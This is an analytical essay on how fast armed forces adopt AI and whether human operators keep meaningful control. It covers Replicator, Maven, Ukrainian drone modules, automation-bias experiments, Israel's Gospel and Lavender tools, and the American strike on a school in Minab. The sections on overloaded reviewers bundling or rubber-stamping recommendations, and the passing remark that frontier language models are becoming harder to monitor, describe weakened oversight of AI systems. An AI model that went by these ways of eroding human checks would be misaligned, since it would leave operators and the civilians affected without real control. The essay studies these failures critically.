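The best-known disappointment is Replicator, which the Biden administration launched in 2023 to deliver "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had already performed poorly in Ukraine, where comparable drones usually cost less than $1,000.

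Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed procedure in interviews with Steckler. The programme had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and warhead.

American procurement is not always slow. SpektreWorks, a firm with possibly as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for the LUCAS attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. But SpektreWorks was copying Iran's own Shahed, a simple design that had already worked in war and that Russia has used in huge numbers. The project's speed is therefore weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon could field a drone that chooses its own targets.

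Maven has spread to 100,000 desks, but its work on that kind of drone has gone worse, and its software did not run reliably on them. Its engineers tried to move their computer vision from satellite images onto the drones themselves and trained it on pictures of Chinese warships. It could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Bateman and Manson, the effort then faltered because each type of drone needed its own integration, the algorithms arrived late, and some manufacturers preferred their own software.

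### Ukraine's $300 modules

Ukraine has put AI into hardware faster than the United States by using it for much simpler tasks. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes an AI guidance module for about $300, the kind that helps a drone keep flying through jamming. Steckler cites an estimate from a March 2025 CSIS report that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

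Such modules spread because they lower the cost of getting a drone to its target. The Cipher Brief puts the price of an attack drone at as little as $400. If 10 to 20 per cent get through, each arrival takes five to ten drones and costs $2,000 to $4,000. Adding a $300 module raises the price of each drone to $700, but at a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent, the cost per arrival falls to between $875 and $1,000. A drone that arrives does not always destroy its target, and the precision of these strikes remains low.

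Each of these systems still needs at least one pilot, and often a crew, though the experimental Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia appears to be an exception. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that autonomy is not about to replace them. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law himself called claims about swarms of cooperating drones "overstated". Many units avoid jamming with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and keeps the pilot in full control.

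The war has also shortened testing in Ukraine. Before 2022, approval of an unmanned system took one to two years, and it now takes as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. This works well for a cheap drone whose failures are obvious to its operator, but much less well for software that proposes targets. A wrong proposal may look exactly like a right one, and the officer who approves it may never find out that it was wrong.

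### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler's study is the most thorough recent case for the view that adoption is slow. He draws on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. He uses autonomous drones as his case study because he considers them among the hardest AI systems to adopt. Building on Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory and Ding's work on diffusion, he sorts the barriers to adopting them into eight overlapping categories. He then asks which barriers would remain in a total war against an equal such as China.

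| Barrier | An example from Steckler | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models that run on small devices perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones for a decade, though units left the drones behind when they deployed | Resistance at first, then change under pressure |
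| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts | Much faster |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but missing components and costly labour remain |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout drone first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 | Faster, down to some minimum of safety |
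| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain delayed an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Complex, however urgent the need |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Human approval stays for now, though a much larger and faster war could change that |

Steckler argues, mostly from history, that a country in a total war would fight largely with what it had built and practised with beforehand. Governments can change policy quickly in wartime. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, the United States set up a board with sweeping powers over industry, and Ukrainian leaders dropped their early doubts about small piloted drones once troops at the front needed them. But governments cannot create a battery industry quickly by decree, and rushed production can yield unreliable weapons. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into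 production during the Second World War and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy.

Steckler's argument is convincing for drones, but it is limited evidence on the pace of adoption. He picked examples of delay to illustrate his categories and did not measure how long a representative set of programmes took. He also says that software is simpler to build and spread, although it will still run into technical limits and institutional resistance.

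Several of the barriers to adoption that Steckler identifies as likely to weaken in a war, including testing and permission to fire, are also safeguards. A force that adopts AI slowly in peacetime could therefore adopt it fast, with fewer checks, just when a mistake would do the most harm. The Pentagon has already weakened one of these safeguards without a great war, cutting the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent in May 2025. Steckler wants the department to expand its testing and preserve human authority over the use of force.

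The Apache and Shadow episode also counts against the view that moving slowly leads to correction. Steckler's squadron took part. Crews knew that the pairing did not work, but they had few ways to report it, and persisting with it helped their careers. The Army named the squadron its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing its end.

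### China

Much less is publicly known about how far China's armed forces have adopted AI. In industry, Steckler reports that Chinese companies make over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones and 90 per cent of those sold in the United States, and that China is on course to control the market for the simpler chips that drones need in large numbers. He thinks that China has invested in the means of spreading technology and that the United States lacks them, whereas Ding argues that China has a diffusion deficit.

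No figures comparable to Maven's user counts or strike totals support either view. A report that Chinese troops train to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms suggests that China takes American military AI seriously, but not that China relies on military AI itself. China should face lower industrial barriers than the United States, but whether its cultural and bureaucratic barriers are also lower is unknown. Confident claims that China is ahead or behind in military use of AI therefore deserve little weight.

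Manson says the Pentagon started Maven because it feared having to fight China. American adoption of military AI has followed beliefs about Chinese progress, and those beliefs can speed up adoption even if they are wrong.

### Fast targeting in an unchanged army

Steckler finds that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes but has neither brought strategic success in Iran nor changed how America fights. He compares the strike totals with officials' counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam. His argument is a good answer to the claim that AI has already transformed war.

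Harm can grow without any such transformation, because the same error rate produces more mistakes when more targets are struck. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of struck targets are mistakes. At the old limit of 100 targets a day, 38 days of bombing would produce 38 mistakes, while 13,000 targets would produce 130. To keep the number at 38, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.3 per cent. Better data and less tired analysts might achieve that, and CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but it offers no error rates to support this. The evidence on the other side is anecdotal. For example, GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". Investigators are still examining the strike on a school in Minab,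 and one case could not establish an error rate anyway.

Even 130 mistaken strikes would be far below a societal-scale disaster. Faster targeting could contribute to one only if it made wars easier to start or harder to stop, or carried over into a confrontation between nuclear powers. This might happen through overconfidence. Stanley has said that the Pentagon tends to underestimate how long its wars will last, and leaders who can hit 1,000 targets on the first day may be more likely to expect a short war. This is conjecture, and there is no public evidence that faster targeting influenced the decision to attack Iran. But such overconfidence would not require autonomous weapons or any change in how the army is organised.

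### Where the pace premise holds

Armed forces have been slow to adopt weapons that find and attack targets on their own. The United States has few of them after nine years of effort and several billion dollars, and even Ukraine, which has strong reasons to hurry, still relies on human pilots. People who worry about large autonomous forces probably have some years to act, unless a major war breaks out.

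The premise looks wrong for decision-support software, which came into wide use quickly, apparently before rigorous testing and despite known faults. Maven grew from about 5,000 users to more than 100,000 in two and a half years. In the memo that DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes, Feinberg presented rigorous testing standards as a benefit of the status Maven was about to receive. Language models still invent facts and tend to agree with the user, and according to GZERO Media, the US military knows this and does not yet have sufficient fixes.

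Oversight of Maven moved more slowly than its engineering. Engineers improved the algorithms a great deal in the seven years between Maven's first use in a war and its rapid growth, and a defender of the premise could argue that this was plenty of time for the Pentagon to find and correct problems. But the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the geospatial agency did not announce a joint evaluation of how well the agency had integrated Maven until September 2024 (DoD OIG, *Project Announcement*, 2024), when American forces had been using it in war zones for almost seven years.

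## What an operator needs in order to control a system

When an armed force installs software faster than it can test it, a lot depends on the people who approve what the software recommends. To catch its mistakes, as the control premise assumes, an operator needs five things:

1. **Reliability.** The system does what people tell it to do, and they know roughly how often it fails.
2. **Independent information.** The operator can check a recommendation against something other than the system's own output.
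3. **Time.** The operator can finish that check before the decision is due.
4. **Skill.** The operator knows enough about the targets and the system to recognise a mistake, even under stress.
5. **Authority.** The operator can refuse, and a reasonable refusal will not ruin a career.

An officer can still press "approve" when one of the five conditions is missing, and the log will look the same as if all five were met. The log therefore shows formal approval but not whether the officer had effective control, which depends on the five conditions. Most of these conditions can be met to varying degrees.

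The list is close to what scholars and diplomats call "meaningful human control", a standard that came out of UN talks on autonomous weapons. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes a similar list by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, which requires trained operators, a predictable and well-tested system, adequate information about the target and the setting, and a real chance to step in. Lushenko adds that it is unclear how to measure any of these things. The US government prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems.

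*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control more generally, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. An operator without independent information cannot sense properly, and one without authority cannot intervene. People can also lose control when neither they nor the software has changed, because the workload has outgrown their capacity. For example, a reviewer who can check 50 targets a day loses control if the flow rises to 500 a day.

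Chin and colleagues also think control is always relative to a person and a level. A general may get exactly the campaign he ordered while the captain who approves the targets has no real say in which buildings the bombs hit.

Whether reviewers have enough time depends on how many there are. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes ten minutes, though some targets need days of work. At the rate of about 342 targets a day early in the Iran war, checking them all would take 57 hours a day, or seven to eight people on eight-hour shifts. At the 5,000 a day claimed for Maven, it would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people. For targets that planners know about in advance, a lack of time often results from a decision about staffing, but extra staff help little when a missile may arrive in two minutes.

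Independent information is harder to supply. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. War on the Rocks describes a different problem, the "triage trap", in which the software narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. More time does not solve this problem, because the commander cannot judge options that the software has not shown.

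Reliability may be getting harder to establish as well, since there is growing evidence that frontier language models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Two failures in air defence

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew decide what to shoot at. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had recorded the plane climbing while men in the control room reported it descending.

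On either account, the system worked, the crew had the right information, and the captain had the authority to hold fire. But they lacked the skill to read the evidence correctly under stress, and they had only minutes to notice the mistake.

By contrast, the Patriot accidents of 2003 began with an error by the automated aid, according to Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft on separate occasions, killing the two crew of a British Tornado and the American pilot of an F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents partly on failures in Patriot's automatic tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" equipment, which helps it distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, the first error led to further human and machine failures. This happened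 more easily because the units tended to leave the system on its automatic settings.

Reliability failed first in the Patriot case. A sceptical operator might still have prevented the deaths, but in a unit that normally uses the automatic setting, an operator who objects has to go against the way everyone works. That weakens the operator's authority to refuse, whatever their formal powers.

Crews need to know when their system is likely to be wrong, which is hard to learn when real attacks are rare. A general instruction to trust the machine would have helped on the *Vincennes* but made things worse in the Patriot batteries, and an instruction to distrust it would have had the opposite effect.

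### Experiments with the public

The Patriot type of error is called automation bias, and the *Vincennes* type is called *algorithm aversion*, which means trusting one's own judgment over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is better.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both in an experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of the real rounds, after answering, they received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the source of the advice as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or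 still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how this varied with people's background in AI. After AI advice, the figure was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But the differences are fairly small, and the figures include all changed answers, whether or not the advice was right. Taking advice was often sensible, because the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin.

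Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes more vivid in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants watched eight grey images flash past for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but its opinions were in fact random.

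When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in a first experiment with 135 participants and 67.3 per cent of the time in a second, online experiment with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. People who felt sure of their first answer were more likely to keep it.

These are very high rates of deference, but the participants had no way to check anything, because the symbol had disappeared and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. In the second experiment they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and following it would have been reasonable if that were true. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

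*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. (In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Participants could have worked out the right answers themselves, but they had an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, reports that they followed it about three quarters of the time when it was wrong, and that they felt more confident in their answers even after it had misled them.

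A time limit of 30 seconds roughly tripled the odds that people would follow the faulty assistant. Someone who would otherwise follow it half the time (odds of one to one) would follow it about three quarters of the time (three to one). This is a large effect, and it bears directly on an operator's need for time.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Only about half of the rounds contained wrong advice, so the chance of following it when it appeared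 was about twice these figures. The researchers estimated that chance at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, using a statistical model that adjusts for skill at the task, age and other factors.

The cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested, as they should. They changed their answer almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

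Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than credulity. That figure looks inflated. The cadets received correct advice in about half of their 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. That would mean the cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. But they had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so their own first answers would usually have agreed with correct advice. The count therefore seems to include everyone who kept their answer, even those who were already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

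Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The researchers tested a close replica of a real AI targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The main result, reported in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), was that participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The aversion fell when the researchers added features that explained the recommendations.

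This is probably the most realistic experiment so far, although no experiment can reproduce the pressure soldiers face months into a war. It is evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes, but aversion protects civilians only if people reject bad recommendations more often than good ones. Similarly, explanations that make people accept more good recommendations may also make them accept more bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow.

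Advice also sways people on questions that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would cause about six million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

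After the first piece of advice, 49 per cent of the cadets advised by the robot changed their minds, as did 48 per cent of those advised by the human. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds without it. If the result holds, replacing a machine with a human analyst would not make officers less suggestible. However, human analysts disagree with one another, while copies of one system may give every headquarters the same bad advice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this danger "algorithmic monoculture".

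Research on more senior officers has mostly measured their attitudes. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust hypothetical AI systems in a large war. On a scale from zero to one, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also preferred systems that left people some control. These preferences are sensible, but they don't show how the officers would respond to a wrong recommendation at the end of a long shift.

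### How far the results carry over

Horowitz and Kahn originally argued that members of the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. Their follow-up with Samotin found that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Training may explain the difference, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had made AI much more familiar. Either way, studies of the public probably overstate how readily a trained crew would follow wrong advice on a task it knows well.

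Training doesn't eliminate automation bias, and West Point cadets are still students. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice.

In other respects the experiments were easier than the real job. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments answered before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing machine-generated targets usually sees the machine's answer first. The participants also handled ten or twelve cases, and no superior was waiting for the result.

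The advice in those two experiments was also wrong about half the time, and no army would keep a system that bad. A good system creates a different problem, because people stop looking for mistakes that they hardly ever find. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

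A calculation using rates from opposite ends of the experiments shows why this matters. Suppose a mediocre system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and alert reviewers let through 8 per cent of the wrong ones, as the cadets did. Eight mistakes get past them. Now suppose a much better system makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, but its reviewers have grown complacent and let through 75 per cent of those mistakes, as the people in Shaw and Nave's puzzles did. Seven or eight mistakes get past them, so the two armies' safety records look about equally good. But if an enemy then learns to deceive the better system and it makes 100 mistakes, the complacent reviewers will let through 75.

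### Training, design and taking people out

Kahn, one of the researchers behind the aircraft experiments, is optimistic about what armed forces can do. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), she argues that armed forces have unusual control over their users because they can train them, test the whole system and write the procedures. They also have decades of experience with complicated automation. The West Point results are consistent with this, though they do not prove that training was the cause.

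Software design can also help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. Such measures have reduced overtrust in an experiment, but the task was planning healthy meals. They also take time, which armies buy the software to save. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers practise challenging AI advice and to keep a way of working without it. They fear that officers who always defer to the AI will never develop the judgment they need to disagree with it. That is plausible, but their case rests mainly on Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, and they do not measure any loss of skill.

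A fair assessment must also compare these errors with those people make without software. The *Vincennes* crew would have done better to trust its machine. In an experiment by Graybeal, a former US Army engineering psychologist, soldiers searched scenes for threats with and without visual cues to the threats' locations. The cues helped substantially, but imprecise cues had negative effects. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite a 2024 review in which such teams could outperform people alone. Both findings can be true because a team may do better than a person alone but worse than the machine alone.

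Adding a person makes performance worse when the machine does best alone. Kahn gives the example of Navy F/A-18 fighter pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the climb more accurately than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells the pilot to stay out of the control loop and watch closely.

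This is a good argument against treating human involvement as a safeguard in itself, but it applies to only part of military AI. A catapult launch is the same physical problem every time. Engineers know what a good launch looks like, and they can test the computer on thousands of them before anyone's life depends on it. Nobody can test a targeting system that way on whether a particular van is carrying fighters or a family, because the enemy will try to make the van look innocent and the army may never learn the answer. Kahn herself wants better training and design, and does not propose taking people out of targeting decisions.

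Training will not remove the incentive to agree either. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who trusts his own expertise and turns out to be wrong may look negligent or reckless. A commander who followed the AI can argue that he used the most advanced tool available. An ambitious officer who is 60 per cent sure that the AI is wrong therefore has a good reason to approve its recommendation.

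### What overloaded staff do

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, doubt that people can stay in control of a fast, AI-driven war. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they use a scene from an old television comedy as their example. Two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt, and when the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and hiding them in their clothes. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and orders the belt sped up further.

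Hill and Gerras expect military staff to behave in a similar way when decisions arrive faster than they can handle them. Asking for help will not work if everyone else is just as busy, and giving up goes against military culture, so people will improvise. They may do any of the following:

- **Bundle decisions.** An officer approves a package of recommendations without looking at each one. With 20 targets in a package and ten minutes to review it, each target gets 30 seconds.
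- **Defer.** An officer accepts recommendations without the checks that procedure requires, as some Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza.
- **Change the settings.** Staff lower the priority of some decisions, cut the amount of information on the screen, or let the software handle more cases by itself, all without permission.

Each of these clears the queue and leaves a record of human approval, so supervisors see a working system and may send more work through it. Bundling also reduces the officer's role to supervising software that makes the individual choices, though the officer is still officially in the loop.

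The argument is a prediction for which Hill and Gerras offer very little data, but some evidence fits it. The effect of the time limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzles is consistent with it, and *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites research on AI-enabled weapon systems so fast that their controllers already feel outpaced and overwhelmed. The argument is weaker for planned bombing, where commanders can slow the queue or add reviewers. It is strongest for air defence and for battles between large numbers of drones, where the enemy sets the pace.

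Hill and Gerras conclude that armies will eventually let machines decide, because keeping people in the process will slow it down and give only an illusion of control. Their account of overload could equally be a reason for an army to process fewer targets. An army's choice between the two depends on how much it fears losing to a faster opponent.

If this account of improvisation is right, neither counting approvals nor asking officers whether they feel in control will reveal the problem. A better test would be to insert known false recommendations into the queue during exercises and count how many the reviewers stop. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags.

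## Targets proposed by machines and approved by people in Gaza and Iran

No army is known to have published results from planting false targets in its own review queue. The next best evidence comes from two wars in which people approved targets that software had proposed or sorted. The evidence from Gaza is mostly testimony from Israeli intelligence officers about everyday practice. In Iran, investigators and journalists have reconstructed a single mistake, the American strike on a school in the town of Minab, in unusual detail.

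### The Gospel and Lavender

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israel's air force ran out of targets. Yuval Abraham, a journalist at +972 Magazine, says it bombed the same places twice to keep up the pressure. In 2019 Israeli military intelligence set up a targeting directorate with hundreds of staff to find more targets.

The directorate's best-known tool is the Gospel, which searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that seem to belong to Hamas or other armed groups and recommends them for bombing. An analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Lavender lists men as possible targets when it links them to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Once officers accept a target, a planning program called Fire Factory works out the munitions, assigns aircraft and drones, and proposes a timetable, all in minutes rather than the hours this used to take.

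Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the directorate's system produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, whereas analysts had previously found 50 a year. He also said that the military attacked half of the system's targets, which would be about 550 over the 11-day war. That is hard to reconcile with another figure, that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in the war came from the Gospel. Kohavi may have been counting everything the directorate produced. But even 200 targets in 11 days is more than 100 times the old rate.

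The Gospel's data also had a gap, according to a report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. When analysts decided that a site was not a target, they discarded the intelligence on it. The system therefore had many examples of targets but lacked examples of innocent places that resemble them, which are the most important examples for avoiding mistakes.

### Twenty seconds a name

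In April 2024, +972 and its sister site Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers and shared them with *The Guardian*. The officers said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The army had approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of the list and finding 90 per cent of it correct. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972, officers used that time mainly to check that the target was a man.

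If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on the list. That figure is uncertain, because neither the size of the sample nor the test for a correct entry is public. An army that counts anyone with loose ties to Hamas as an operative will find fewer errors than one that counts only fighters. The figure is also not a death toll, because Israel did not attack everyone on the list, and it leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on men whom Lavender had identified correctly.

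An error rate of 10 per cent would matter much less if reviewers caught the errors. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes per name, the review would take about 6,200 hours. A directorate with hundreds of staff could probably have assigned 20 officers to the work, and they could have finished it in 39 eight-hour days.

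The officer's account also suggests that time was not the main problem. Checking 48 targets for 20 seconds each takes 16 minutes, and checking them for ten minutes each would fill an eight-hour shift. He may have had other duties, but another source said that a junior militant did not justify the manpower, so "you're willing to take the margin of error of using artificial intelligence". On this account, the army could have checked targets properly but decided it wasn't worth it.

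The authority of the people approving targets seems to have weakened too. *The Guardian* reported that in previous wars officers discussed whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser then signed off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 the process became much faster, and superiors pressed officers to produce more targets. The Israeli personnel who distrusted a replica of a targeting aid in the experiment faced no such pressure, which may explain why the testimony differs so much from the experiment's result.

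Israel denies the account and calls some of the claims baseless. It says that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also says that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides disagree about what to call the software and, more importantly, about how officers checked the targets it proposed. Both could be telling the truth about the checks, since an army can require independent checks while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on them. The accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how a whole army behaved. The army could settle the matter by publishing its review logs with the names removed, but it has not done so.

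### How a school became a target

The Pentagon has investigated the Minab strike but had not published its report by mid-October 2026. Most of what is public comes from officials who spoke to CNN or to Bloomberg, whose fullest account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Put together, their accounts give this sequence:

1. In 2013 the school building was part of a compound belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
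2. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official targeting database, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) explains.
3. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database. Known as MIDB, it dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.
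4. In February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and analysts rushed to update thousands of records. They started with mobile targets and whatever most threatened American forces, and did not get through all the fixed sites.
5. The Pentagon's targeting platform displayed warnings that some records were years old and needed checking again. A flagged target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*. CNN's sources say that senior commanders set the warnings aside to save time.
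6. Staff fed the site into the Maven Smart System with its old military label, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, and Maven cut much of the work to minutes.
7. The target then went through further reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express. Nobody from the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which ran the war, looked at the site. Cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced that team from ten people to one.
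8. On the morning of 28 February, Tomahawk missiles hit the school twice. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first, according to UN findings that YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes.

The people in step 7 may have had time, skill and authority, but they had no independent information. Suppose five reviewers, each using a separate source, each have a 50 per cent chance of spotting a wrong label. The chance that all five miss it is about 3 per cent (0.5 to the fifth power). If all five rely on the same wrong record, the last four reviews add almost no chance of catching the error.

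### The dead and the inquiries

Counts of the dead range from about 156 to 182. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor gave 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while unnamed independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Amnesty International also gives 156. The higher numbers come from Iranian state media, and news outlets report them inconsistently. NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) gives 168 dead in total, but Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, gives 168 children and 14 teachers, probably because someone mistook a total for a count of children.

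In March, the chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Iran spoke of more than 168 deaths (UN News, 2026). In September, the mission gave a lower toll of more than 150, including about 120 children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). A figure in the mid-150s therefore has the best support.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike. Admiral Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to investigate, and the general submitted the report in April. The officials who described its findings to Bloomberg listed outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts to the civilian-harm teams and too much reliance on AI. They saw an accumulation of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report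 back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

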